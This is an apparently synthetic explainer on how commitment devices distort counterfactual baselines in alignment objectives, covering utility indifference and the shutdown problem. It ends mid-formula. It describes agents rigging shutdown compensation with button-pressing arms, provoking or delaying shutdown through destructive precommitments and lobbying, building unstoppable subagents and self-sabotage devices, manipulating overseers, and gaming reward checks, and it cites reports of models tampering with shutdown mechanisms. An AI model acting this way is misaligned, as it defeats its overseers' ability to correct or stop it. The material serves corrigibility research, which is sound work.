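# How commitment devices defeat counterfactual baselines in alignment objectives

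## Counterfactual baselines and commitment devices

In AI alignment, a counterfactual baseline is a hypothetical outcome that an objective compares with what actually happens. Some proposed objectives score an AI system on the difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been if the system had done nothing, nobody had pressed its shutdown button, or nobody had read its answer. A commitment device is anything that fixes in advance what a system, or something it builds, will do in a given circumstance. The hypothetical outcome depends partly on commitment devices already in place when the hypothetical begins, so a system that can set them up may be able to change the baseline, and therefore its score, while barely changing what actually happens.

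### Agents, objectives and baselines

An agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. A complete policy assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every history of observations the agent could meet, including histories that never occur. An objective is a formula that assigns a number to each course of events. Designers train or program the agent to maximize the expected value of that number, which is its average weighted by probability.

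The simplest objectives score only the outcome, so they reward or penalize the agent for things it didn't cause. If a program that schedules hospital operations is scored by the number of patients who recover, its score rises in a mild winter and falls in an epidemic, whatever the program does. Penalties can do more damage. A household robot that loses points for every change in the house since the morning loses points when someone eats the bread, so it has a reason to stop people from eating bread.

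Subtracting a baseline deals with both cases. If the score is the number of recoveries minus the number that would have occurred without the program, the effect of the winter cancels out. If the robot is penalized only for changes that would not have happened without it, it receives no penalty for the bread. Let s be the actual state of the world, s′ the baseline state and V the value of a state. An objective that rewards improvement gives a reward of V(s) − V(s′). An objective that discourages side effects subtracts a penalty d(s, s′), where the deviation measure d is a formula for how far s is from s′.

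Nobody can observe s′, so the designer has to specify the history that leads to it. This includes the branch point, when the counterfactual history departs from the actual one, and what the agent does afterward. The usual choice is the noop, the action of doing nothing for one time step. "Had the robot done nothing" could mean nothing since its owner first switched it on, or nothing for the last second only, and the house would generally be in a different state in each case.

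The designer also has to choose whether to suppose the robot's inactivity by conditioning or by intervening. Conditioning revises every belief in light of the event, including beliefs about what led to it, while intervening leaves the causes as they were and follows only the effects. For example, conditioning on a neighbour's car being missing from her drive suggests that she has gone to work and the house is empty. If we instead intervene to remove the car, as though somebody had towed it, she may well be asleep upstairs. Similarly, conditioning on the robot's inactivity suggests a power cut, which would also have spoiled the food in the fridge, whereas the power stays on if we intervene to make the robot inactive.

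An objective that holds the agent responsible only for its own effects needs the interventional reading. That reading keeps fixed everything that happened before the branch point, some of which the agent may have caused.

### Commitment in bargaining theory

Economists studied the manipulation of hypothetical outcomes long before anyone proposed to train machines on them. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) described tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher does little good, since the seller knows it is false. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house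 is worth to him, so he would sincerely refuse it and the seller must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

Threats work the same way. A driver who threatens to ram any car that does not give way has no wish to do it, either before the other driver refuses or after. He may still gain by making the collision automatic, because the threat can make other drivers give way. Schelling pointed out that the more certain the punishment is if the other side refuses, the less likely it is to be carried out. A successful commitment of this kind therefore leaves little trace in what happens, because its effect is on what would have happened if the other side had refused.

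Schelling also noted that a commitment works only if the other party sees and understands it. Two parties who bind themselves at the same time, by letters that cross in the post, end up stuck with incompatible demands. A bet with a third party can be undone, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. Dutta (2024) built a formal model on Schelling's theory in which backing down is costly but possible, and found that how firmly a player can commit depends on how much the player demands.

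*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) added threats to a theory of bargaining that bears even more directly on baselines. If the two sides fail to agree, they receive the payoffs (d₁, d₂), called the disagreement point. Nash's earlier bargaining solution picks, from all the payoff pairs the two could reach together, the pair (u₁, u₂) that maximises the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). The disagreement point is thus a counterfactual baseline, because it determines the terms of an agreement even though it never occurs if the parties agree. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) summarises the 1953 model in two stages. Each side first chooses a threat, and the two threats together fix the disagreement point. The bargaining solution then divides the gains relative to that point.

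Suppose A and B have 10 to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 5 each. Now suppose A commits to an action that would leave A with −1 and B with −5 if they disagree. This moves the disagreement point to (−1, −5), and the solution now gives A 7 and B 3, because the product of their gains over the disagreement point is largest when each gains 8. A gets 2 more than before and never has to carry out the threat, because the two reach an agreement. When both can make threats, each chooses the threat that serves them best given the other's.

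The model assumes that the players will carry out their threats if talks fail, an assumption that has worried economists. *Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* (1993) extends the model so that players choose whether to commit to their threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) shows that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. A machine that can build the enforcement mechanism itself may satisfy the assumption even more easily.

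### The contractor and the demolition firm

A site owner hires a contractor to improve her site. She wants to pay him only for what he adds, so they agree that his fee will be the value of the site when he has finished minus the value it would have had if he had not turned up. The site would have been worth 10 without him and is worth 12 when he finishes, so he earns 2.

The week before he starts, he orders a demolition firm to level the site at noon on the first day unless he is standing on it. He turns up, the order lapses, and he does the same work as before. The site is again worth 12, but without him it would now have been worth 0, so under the agreement he earns 12. Of that, 2 is for building and 10 is for preventing a demolition that he ordered himself.

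The owner's rule still leaves her as well off as she would have been without the contractor, as she intended, but she now keeps 0 after paying him instead of 10. Schelling allowed that a seller in her place might refuse the deal out of spite. A payment formula has no term for spite, so the trick works as long as whoever applies the formula knows about the demolition order and calculates the counterfactual correctly, and the contractor gains more when the baseline is more accurate.

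The arrangement can also do real damage. Suppose traffic has a 5% chance of keeping the contractor away. Without the order, the expected value of the site is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 10 = 11.9. With the order, it is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, because one time in twenty the firm destroys a site worth 10. The contractor's expected fee rises from 1.9 to 11.4, so he gladly accepts the risk.

The baseline depends on the branch point, which the agreement places on the morning he is due to arrive. By then he has already placed the order with the demolition firm, so the order stands in both the actual and the counterfactual history. Treating his absence as evidence or as an intervention makes no difference, because neither cancels the order. Moving the branch point to before he placed the order restores the baseline of 10 and the fee of 2, provided the owner can tell when he placed it.

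The contractor needs a different manoeuvre when the owner uses penalties. Suppose the site is worth 10, and he can strip it of copper and timber worth 5 to him, which would reduce the site's value to 4. To discourage him, the owner charges him one unit for every unit by which the site's value differs from what it would have been without him. Stripping the site now brings in 5 and costs 6, so he leaves it alone. The demolition order would help him only a little. It would lower the baseline to 0, so stripping the site would bring in 5 and cost 4, for a gain of 1, while leaving it untouched would cost him 10.

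He does much better by ordering a second crew to strip the site in the same way if he stays at home. The baseline is then 4, the same as the value of the site he leaves behind, so the penalty is 0 and he keeps the 5. An agent rewarded for improving on the baseline wants to make it as bad as possible, while an agent penalized for deviating from the baseline wants it to resemble what the agent already plans to do.

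### Commitments open to software

Contractors and house buyers have to bind themselves with bets, laws and other people, but software may have better means of commitment. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda about conflict between advanced AI systems, defines credibility as whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. An agent can make a threat credible by removing the option of backing out or making that option unattractive. Clifton expects AI to change how agents make threats credible, because AI systems may be able to modify themselves, construct successors, enter into computer-mediated contracts, and inspect one another's workings.

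The hard-wired subagent is the closest match to the demolition firm. It is a separate program or machine that an agent builds and starts with fixed instructions and no way to call it back. Schelling described a human version, a negotiator whose instructions nobody can change in time and whose inflexibility the other side can see. Subagents matter for baselines because they keep running while their maker does nothing, so an objective that replaces the agent's own actions with noops does not remove the subagent's actions.

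Self-modification works against fewer baselines. An agent can rewrite its own code or goals so that it later does something it would otherwise have declined to do, but this changes nothing in a counterfactual where the agent only takes noops. It matters when the counterfactual leaves the agent running, for example when it supposes only that nobody presses a button. Contracts have the weakness Schelling found in the bet, since somebody may have the power to waive them.

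Readable source code offers another way to commit, because a program can make its behaviour depend on the text of another program. Clifton describes a construction by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Clifton's version, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and the partner −3. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two programs therefore cooperate, and each player gets −1. A player who submitted a different program would face defection and get at most −2, so neither has a reason to switch. This commitment is reliable only to the extent that the code determines what the player does. Clifton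 gives the example of two robots that make their moves by pressing buttons, where reading a robot's program does not prove that its finger will follow the program's output.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's agenda, has since published a second agenda that describes more specifically what AI commitments might look like. Its leading example is an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. The Center also counts changes to an agent's values or to how it makes decisions as commitments. It takes seriously the danger Schelling saw in letters that cross in the mail. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and if each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may discover too late that their demands add up to 120%. An escape clause, under which an AI drops its demand if it finds an incompatible one, does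 not necessarily solve this, because each AI may fear that a rival who sees the clause will exploit it by demanding more.

The Center's agenda focuses mainly on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs might agree to bargain as they would have anyway but, if talks fail, to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The starting strategies serve as a baseline, and they are vulnerable to the contractor's trick because an agent that expects the simulation to make any conflict less harmful risks less by starting with a higher demand.

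The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two safeguards. Participation independence requires an agent's demands to be the same as if the other side had declined to take part. Foreknowledge independence requires them to be the same as if the agent had known before setting its demands that the other side would refuse. An agent that asks for 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have asked for 50% had it known of a refusal beforehand, satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. The counterfactual branches off after the agent settles on its demand in participation independence, and before it does in foreknowledge independence. The Center has not decided whether foreknowledge independence, the stricter safeguard, is necessary.

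### Two decision theories

Whether an agent needs a commitment device depends on how it reasons about its choices. An agent following causal decision theory chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. For example, if two copies of a deterministic program are in separate rooms, and each can either take $1,000 or send $1,000,000 to the other, neither can affect the other's choice, so both take the $1,000 and get nothing more. A contractor who reasons this way will not wreck a site on a day when nobody has hired him, because by then wrecking it takes effort and brings him nothing. If he wants a ruined site in the baseline, he has to order the wrecking beforehand, while the order can still raise his fee.

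Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The two copies run the same procedure, so each sends the million and receives a million. A contractor who follows this theory may not need a demolition firm. Suppose the owner can predict what he would do if she did not hire him, and she uses that prediction as her baseline. She hires him half the time, and wrecking the site would take effort he values at 1. Before he knows whether she will hire him, a policy of wrecking the site whenever she does not would take 0.5 in effort on average and raise his average fee by 5. He therefore adopts the policy, and the owner has no order or subagent to find. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats a resolution to decide by updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory,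 as a commitment in itself.

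## Utility indifference: compensating an agent for being shut down

Utility indifference is a method for making an AI agent neutral about its own shutdown. If somebody presses the agent's shutdown button, the agent receives compensation based on what it would have achieved otherwise. That hypothetical achievement is the counterfactual baseline. In the best-known version of the method, the agent can raise this baseline by building a small mechanical arm.

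### The shutdown problem

An agent that maximizes almost any quantity has a reason to keep running, because it can usually produce more of that quantity while it is on. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and they studied shutdown as a crude, simple form of correction. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that does useful work, stops when people press its shutdown button, and does not interfere with whether they press it. The problem arises only when an agent is capable enough to disable the button, talk the programmers out of using it, or build other machines that have no button. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes a way to test how AI models respond to shutdown requests, cites experiments in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

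The 2015 model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation that includes whether they pressed it. Finally the agent takes a second action, a₂. The programmers have written two objectives, called utility functions. Uₙ is their first attempt at describing the work they want, and it may contain mistakes. Uₛ rewards shutting down safely. They need to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

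1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes Uₙ.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing shutdown requests from the list, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) keeps all five rules as the standard for its design, which needs an extension only for the rule about subagents.

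### The compensation term

The obvious way to combine the functions is to use Uₙ if nobody presses the button and give a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. If shutting down is worth 3, the agent expects 6.5. Deceiving the programmers so that they never press the button might lower its payoff from 10 to 9, which is still more than 6.5, so it deceives them. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent expects 15 and can get 20 by provoking a press, perhaps by doing something alarming.

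Setting the shutdown reward at exactly 10 removes the agent's incentives to cause or prevent a shutdown, but only while its work is also worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery, it would lose by being shut down, and if it suffers a setback, it would gain.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed an adjustment that keeps up with such changes. His example was an AI guarded by a person with a finger on a detonator. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving, and nobody would need to understand its goals in order to arrange this. Soares and colleagues fitted a variant of the idea to their three-step model. Their U equals Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ + f(a₁) if somebody does, where

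f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | not pressed; a₁] − E[Uₛ | pressed; a₁].

Here E[Uₙ | not pressed; a₁] is the expected value of Uₙ, given that the agent took action a₁ and nobody pressed the button. This bonus compensates the agent for the work it lost. The other part of the formula subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, so that it has no reason to prefer a press.

The definition isn't circular, even though U contains f and f is defined in terms of what the agent earns after a press, which depends on how the agent acts to maximize U. Since f depends only on the first action, it is a constant by the time the agent chooses its second, and adding a constant to every option doesn't change which is best. After a press, the agent therefore maximizes Uₛ and shuts down, whatever the value of f.

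It takes one line to work out how the agent chooses its first action. Let p be the probability of a press given a₁, let n be E[Uₙ | not pressed; a₁], and let s be E[Uₛ | pressed; a₁]. Then f(a₁) = n − s, and the agent's expected utility is

(1 − p)n + p(s + n − s) = n.

Because the probability of a press has dropped out, the agent chooses whichever first action maximizes E[Uₙ | not pressed; a₁], and it will not give up any n to make a press more or less likely. Before the button comes into play, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes Uₙ and is certain nobody will press it.

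### The coin and the arm

An agent can use a commitment device to exploit that certainty. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent whose normal utility, Uₙ, depends on a coin toss, with 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches the toss, whether the button is pressed is independent of how the coin landed, so E[Uₙ | not pressed] is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then means that the coin landed heads, so E[Uₙ | not pressed] is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

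The arm has no effect on the coin, and the extra 5 comes entirely from the compensation. Suppose that shutting down is worth 0 under Uₛ, so that f is 10. If the coin lands heads, the agent earns 10. If it lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent shuts down and receives 10 in compensation, as if the coin had landed heads. Without the arm, it would earn nothing on tails. The formula conditions on the button not being pressed. With the arm in place, that happens only on heads, so the agent's baseline no longer includes tails.

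The trick works just as well when success is very unlikely. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff can arrange for the button to be pressed whenever it loses, and value the gamble as though it were certain to win. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reproduced this in a simulated car factory. The agent could gamble on doubling its output for one time step, but produced nothing in that step if it lost, and an arm then pressed the button. An agent with a version of the 2015 compensation term gambled at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, down to 30%. An agent with no compensation refused at 60% and accepted at 70%, because it took into account what it would lose if the button were pressed.

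An agent that cannot press its own shutdown button can still get people to press it. Soares and colleagues pointed out that it may precommit to destructive acts whenever something disappointing happens, so that the programmers shut it down in exactly those cases. This works even if the programmers sometimes fail to press the button. Suppose the agent wrecks something whenever the coin lands tails, and the programmers press the button 90% of the time when it does and never otherwise. The chance that the coin landed heads given no press is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, and the plan is worth about 9.1. This resembles the driver's threat to ram other cars, except that the agent has no wish to avoid being shut down, because it is compensated for it.

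The agent has the opposite incentive when the button press is tied to good news. If an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove it, because otherwise an unpressed button would mean tails. Likewise, if the programmers tend to shut the agent down after events that Uₙ rates highly, which they might well do if Uₙ contains a mistake, the agent has a reason to change the programmers.

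### Intervening instead of conditioning

Soares and colleagues compared this behaviour to evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing whichever act would be the best news. The philosopher David Lewis had criticized that rule for recommending that people manage the news. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem and left the details to later work.

The fix replaces E[Uₙ | not pressed; a₁] with E[Uₙ | do(not pressed); a₁], where "do" marks an intervention that holds the button up regardless of what else happens. The coin still lands tails half the time and the arm still swings at the button, but the button does not move. The value of building the arm is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so if building it uses any resources, the agent is better off without it. A plan to wreck something on tails also fails, because the intervention holds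 the button up without changing the coin from tails.

A comment on *Stop button: towards a causal solution* describes the same temptation in an agent that has had bad luck and would now rather collect its shutdown reward. The agent could try to frighten people into pressing the button. But if its utility function switches only on a hypothetical intervention that makes people want to shut it down, the agent gains nothing by actually frightening them.

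Armstrong's original formula avoids the arm in a different way. It ties the compensation to a random event that the agent cannot influence, ideally a quantum measurement, which would almost always let the explosion go ahead. It then compares worlds that share the same history up to that event. In the button example, this would work as if a press had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, with compensation equal to what the agent would have expected after a failed press. The worlds branch only after the coin has landed, so the agent cannot remove a bad result from the baseline. If the coin landed tails, it landed tails in the baseline too, and the compensation is 0.

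This also defeats a version of the trick that uses a subagent. Suppose an agent builds a subagent and then goes dormant. The subagent will receive between 1 and 10 units of wire, with each amount equally likely, and will make one paperclip from each unit, for an average of 5.5. The agent could program it to press the agent's button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer. The average given no press is then 8, so the 2015 formula would credit the agent with 8. If the compensation depends on a failed press instead, the agent gets an average of 8 when the subagent doesn't press the button and 3 when it does, so the overall average is still 5.5.

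Even this baseline is an estimate, and an agent may be able to modify its estimator. Before an expected press, it could install an estimator that exaggerates what it would have achieved by working and understates what it will achieve after the change. It can't distort the estimator too far, because the same estimator will guide its later decisions. The double indifference proposal also compensates the agent whenever it changes its estimator, replacing the new estimator's figures for future compensation with the old one's. This second compensation is unnecessary if the agent can switch only to estimators that, according to its current one, will agree with it on average.

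### Subagents that nobody can stop

Intervening removes what the agent gains from the arm, but the agent still plans as if nobody will press the button, so it has no reason to make anything stoppable. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that stops the machines safely when someone presses the button takes slightly longer to write.

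Suppose the site is worth 100 under Uₙ with software that ignores the button and 99.99 with software that obeys it. If someone presses the button, the first option leads to runaway machinery, worth −1,000,000 under Uₛ, and the second to a safe halt, worth 0. Since only the value given no press matters, the agent prefers the software that ignores the button by 0.01, even if it thinks a press is likely. After a press it would lose 1,000,000 under Uₛ, but f would add 100 + 1,000,000, leaving it with 100. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, the agent prefers the option with the higher normal value, however small its advantage and however large the damage after a press.

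They thought this would be harder to repair than the arm, because compensating the agent for losses after shutdown is central to the method. The designer also can't simply make stoppable subagents an absolute priority, since the agent might then use enormous resources to check and recheck that it could shut down.

One remedy is to give the agent a direct stake in both futures. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, considered an agent that maximizes a weighted average,

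q E[Uₙ | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) E[Uₛ | do(pressed)],

where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With q close to 1 this is a form of utility indifference. With q at one half, the runaway machinery scores about −500,000 and the stoppable machinery about 50, so the agent writes the safer software.

Taylor also described how to get the effect of an intervention from real hardware. A hidden mechanism jams the button with some tiny probability, presses it with the same probability, and otherwise does nothing. The agent's score counts only in the two rare cases, where pushing on the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to press the button or guard it. But it does have a reason to gather resources and delay important decisions until it sees whether the button has been pressed. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a related proposal by Taylor and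 Chris Olah, has the agent treat the press as independent of its policy.

### Bets that lose only after a press

An agent that plans as if nobody will press its button will also bet that nobody will. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes a bet sealed in a container that nobody will open for 364 days, so the bet cannot affect whether anyone presses the button. The bet creates one extra paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. An agent that wants paperclips and has the 2015 compensation term values this bet at +1 and accepts it. If the real chance of a press is 99%, the bet loses about 990,000 paperclips on average.

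Intervening does not help, because the calculation still leaves out the case where the agent loses. Taylor found a similar problem with the weighted average. The agent ignores nearly all of the situations it will face, and in the few it does consider, the button's position does not depend on whether anyone pushed it. So the agent will bet that people will push the button and it will stay up, and anyone with normal beliefs can take the other side.

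Taylor's other problem is more dangerous. If people push the button and it jams, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent's score includes cases in which the button jams, so although it is indifferent to whether people push the button, it has a reason to prevent this resistance beforehand, perhaps by manipulating them. Telling people never to use bombs would be a fragile solution.

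The impossibility proof shows that strange betting is a problem for more than one formula. Its example is a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one of them will win. An agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is an eloquent pacifist, so whichever country receives him will probably surrender. He charges a small extra fee to carry a bet against the country he visits.

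| Courier's destination and bet | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

We want the agent to make money without caring who wins. The proof turns this into two conditions. *Sane pure bets* requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected payoff when two actions give Northland the same chance of winning. *Weak indifference* requires the agent to prefer one action over another if it pays more when Northland wins and more when Southland wins, even if it makes the more lucrative outcome less likely. Otherwise, the agent would in effect be giving up money to change who wins.

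If the courier is going to Northland, sane betting requires the agent to bet on Southland. But sending him to Southland with the same bet pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so under weak indifference the agent prefers that. If the courier is going to Southland, sane betting requires a bet on Northland, and under weak indifference the agent then prefers to keep that bet and send him to Northland. The agent rejected this action at the first step, so its preferences are circular. No agent with consistent preferences can therefore satisfy both conditions in every situation.

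The compensated agent breaks the circle by giving up sane betting. Let a Northland victory stand for nobody pressing the button. The agent then considers only the payoffs for a Northland victory, so it sends the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. It expects a payoff of 1.0, although the button is 90% likely to be pressed and the true expected payoff is 0.1. A commenter on the proof suggested a more realistic translation, in which sending the courier to Northland means acting in a way that looks dangerous, and betting on Northland means building factories and laboratories that would be costly to wind down. Under this translation, the agent would alarm its evaluators and then invest as though they would leave it running.

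Giving up sane betting may not be entirely bad. The same commenter imagined an AI that could raise human intelligence through careful studies or with a virus that works faster and also makes people love the AI. If the button is very unlikely to be pressed either way, an agent that bets sanely chooses the virus because it produces more intelligence sooner. The commenter proposed a weighted average much like Taylor's, but conceded that no single utility function seems to represent it. The proof does not rule out a corrigible agent, but a designer who wants indifference has to decide which bad bets the agent may accept and how much it may lose on them.

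### Holtman's car factory

Some of these failures depend on how the designer calculates the compensation. Holtman tested several versions on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can predict its world perfectly. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Electric cars always earn 1 each. Petrol cars earn 2 each until the public presses a button to stop their production, and −2 each afterwards. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use its remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, the public presses the button at the end of the sixth step.

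With no compensation, the agent lobbied for delay at every non-zero level of lobbying power. When one round of lobbying delayed the button press by two steps, the agent lobbied every other step and kept the button unpressed for the factory's whole life. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying, but at 2.5 the agent began lobbying for an earlier press.

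The 2015 compensation term did not stop the lobbying either. The agent could often predict a press with certainty, and an expected value given no press is undefined when the probability of no press is zero. Holtman's simulator substituted 0 for the undefined value, so the term could not balance the rewards. Removing the conditions from the formula worked better, but an agent with strong lobbying power now lobbied for an early press. The formula went back one step to calculate the compensation. If the agent had lobbied in that step and built nine petrol cars, the formula counted them at 2 each under one reward function and −2 each under the other, which produced a spurious bonus of 36. The simulation discounts future rewards, so the bonus was worth more if the press came early.

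Holtman's own correction takes the state of the world when the button is pressed, adds the future reward the agent could earn from there under its normal reward function, and subtracts what it could earn under its shutdown function. With this correction, the agent no longer lobbied at any of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman reported for this version. The arm also no longer made bad gambles worthwhile. The agent gambled only when its chance of winning was at least 50%, although it still had no objection to building an arm when it lost nothing by doing so.

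The corrected agent still plans as if the button will not be pressed. When offered an upgrade to its petrol line just before the button was pressed, it gave up a step's production to build machinery it would never use. It also refused to give up a single car to prevent a fault that would later disable its electric line, so it produced nothing after the press. When it could build a second petrol line run by a subagent, it was indifferent to whether the subagent would obey a stop signal.

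To fix this, Holtman added a large penalty for letting the reward available after a press fall below a minimum. This made the agent protect its electric line and build the stoppable subagent. But the penalty covers only what the shutdown function measures, which is finished cars, so a subagent that makes petrol engines escapes it. For this case, Holtman relied on the expectation that a capable agent will usually want to be able to redirect its subagents. A milder alternative, giving the agent only 90% of the compensation, also discouraged the unstoppable line but brought back a little of the lobbying.

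Holtman also found a commitment device that defeats the correction itself. Proving that the design works requires assuming that the world responds in the same way whichever reward function is stored in the agent's computer. Holtman asked whether the agent could make that assumption false. It could, by building a device that reads the stored function and sabotages electric car production if the pure shutdown function is there.

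The device never goes off, because the computer always holds the combined function. But the compensation is calculated for a hypothetical agent that holds the pure shutdown function, and in that case the sabotage happens. Suppose the agent could earn 20 if it carried on normally and 8 after a press. It should receive 12 in compensation, for a total of 20. With the device in place, the calculation might put its earnings after a press at 0, so it would receive 20 in compensation and still earn 8, for a total of 28. Holtman called this virtual self-sabotage. In the simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. The contractor's demolition order worked in the same way, because it did damage only in the hypothetical history used to set his fee.

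Shielding the computer from outside reading would help, unless a mistaken theory of physics led the agent to believe it could build a detector that worked anyway. Holtman preferred to change the calculation. In the improved version, the imagined agent acts on the shutdown function while its computer still holds the combined one, so the device detects no difference between the two worlds.

Holtman proved that this version behaves as intended before and after the button is pressed, as long as the agent always keeps its reward function intact. The argument that it meets all five desiderata also depends on assuming that tampering with the button takes resources, that the normal reward function adds no separate incentive to tamper, and that the agent has the expected preference for controllable subagents. Holtman later described an agent that satisfied every desideratum on the list and still lobbied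 for other reasons.

### Manipulation for other reasons

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) looked at what an indifferent agent might do to the people who instruct it. They argued that a person controls an agent's shutdown only if the agent meets three conditions. It must be obedient, meaning that it and its subagents shut down whenever the person asks. It must ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask whenever letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. It must also be cautious, meaning that stopping it does no harm on average, because otherwise it could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

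Utility indifference guarantees none of these by itself. The agent has no incentive to maintain equipment that it needs only for shutdown, to avoid building subagents that ignore instructions, or to keep people informed enough to give the right instruction. The weighted average that Taylor considered, which Carey and Everitt call causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to keep its subagents stoppable. Carey and Everitt proved that it also produces obedience if the penalty for disobedience is large enough. But their proof has to assume that the agent's best policy already provides vigilance and caution.

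In one example, a person is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue, and will ask for what they want unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation increases the agent's reward for its normal task, but sometimes stops the person from asking for a shutdown they want. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey the instruction they receive. The person's average utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. Neither agent gains from changing the instruction, but both manipulate the person for the extra reward, which changes the instruction as a side effect.

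## Rewards fixed by what a default policy would have caused

Designers often want an agent's reward to depend on an event the agent can influence. For example, a robot bartender should earn more for serving customers who wear wristbands, but it shouldn't hand out wristbands just to earn more. The compensation term in utility indifference is one way to remove this incentive. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed another, the policy counterfactual, in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. Under this method, the reward depends on whether the event would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy from the start. The baseline branches off before the agent's first action, so it excludes anything the agent builds later.

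### The wristband robot

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot works at a concert where half the customers are adults and half are too young to drink. At the door, it sees whether each customer looks like an adult, and this impression is right two-thirds of the time. It can give the customer a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID, which settles the question but reduces the robot's reward by 1. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1% chance that a human checks the customer's ID, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. Later, the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving a customer with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a customer without one.

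A robot with only the penalties at the door would give wristbands to the customers who look like adults, and one with only the rewards at the bar would serve the customers with wristbands. A robot with both gives everyone a wristband, because this earns a higher average reward than assessing customers honestly. If it assesses them honestly, it gives half of them wristbands and misjudges a third of them, and a human catches 1% of those mistakes, so its average reward is 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300. If it gives everyone a wristband, a human catches it with one customer in 200. It loses 1 on that customer and earns 1 on each of the others, for an average of 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

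To remove this incentive, Armstrong and O'Rourke made the bar reward depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for ID. Adults would have one and minors wouldn't, so the robot now earns 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor. A customer who looks underage has a 1/3 chance of being an adult, so the expected reward for serving them is about 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, with or without a wristband. The robot therefore gains nothing from an undeserved wristband, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

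The default policy only has to provide a sensible baseline. The robot doesn't follow it, and would earn −1 on average under the original reward if it did.

### Why later actions cannot move the baseline

Let X be an event that the agent can influence, let π₀ be the default policy, and let Y be the event that X would have happened under π₀. Given a history h of actions and observations, the probability of Y is

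P(Y | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(X | s, π₀),

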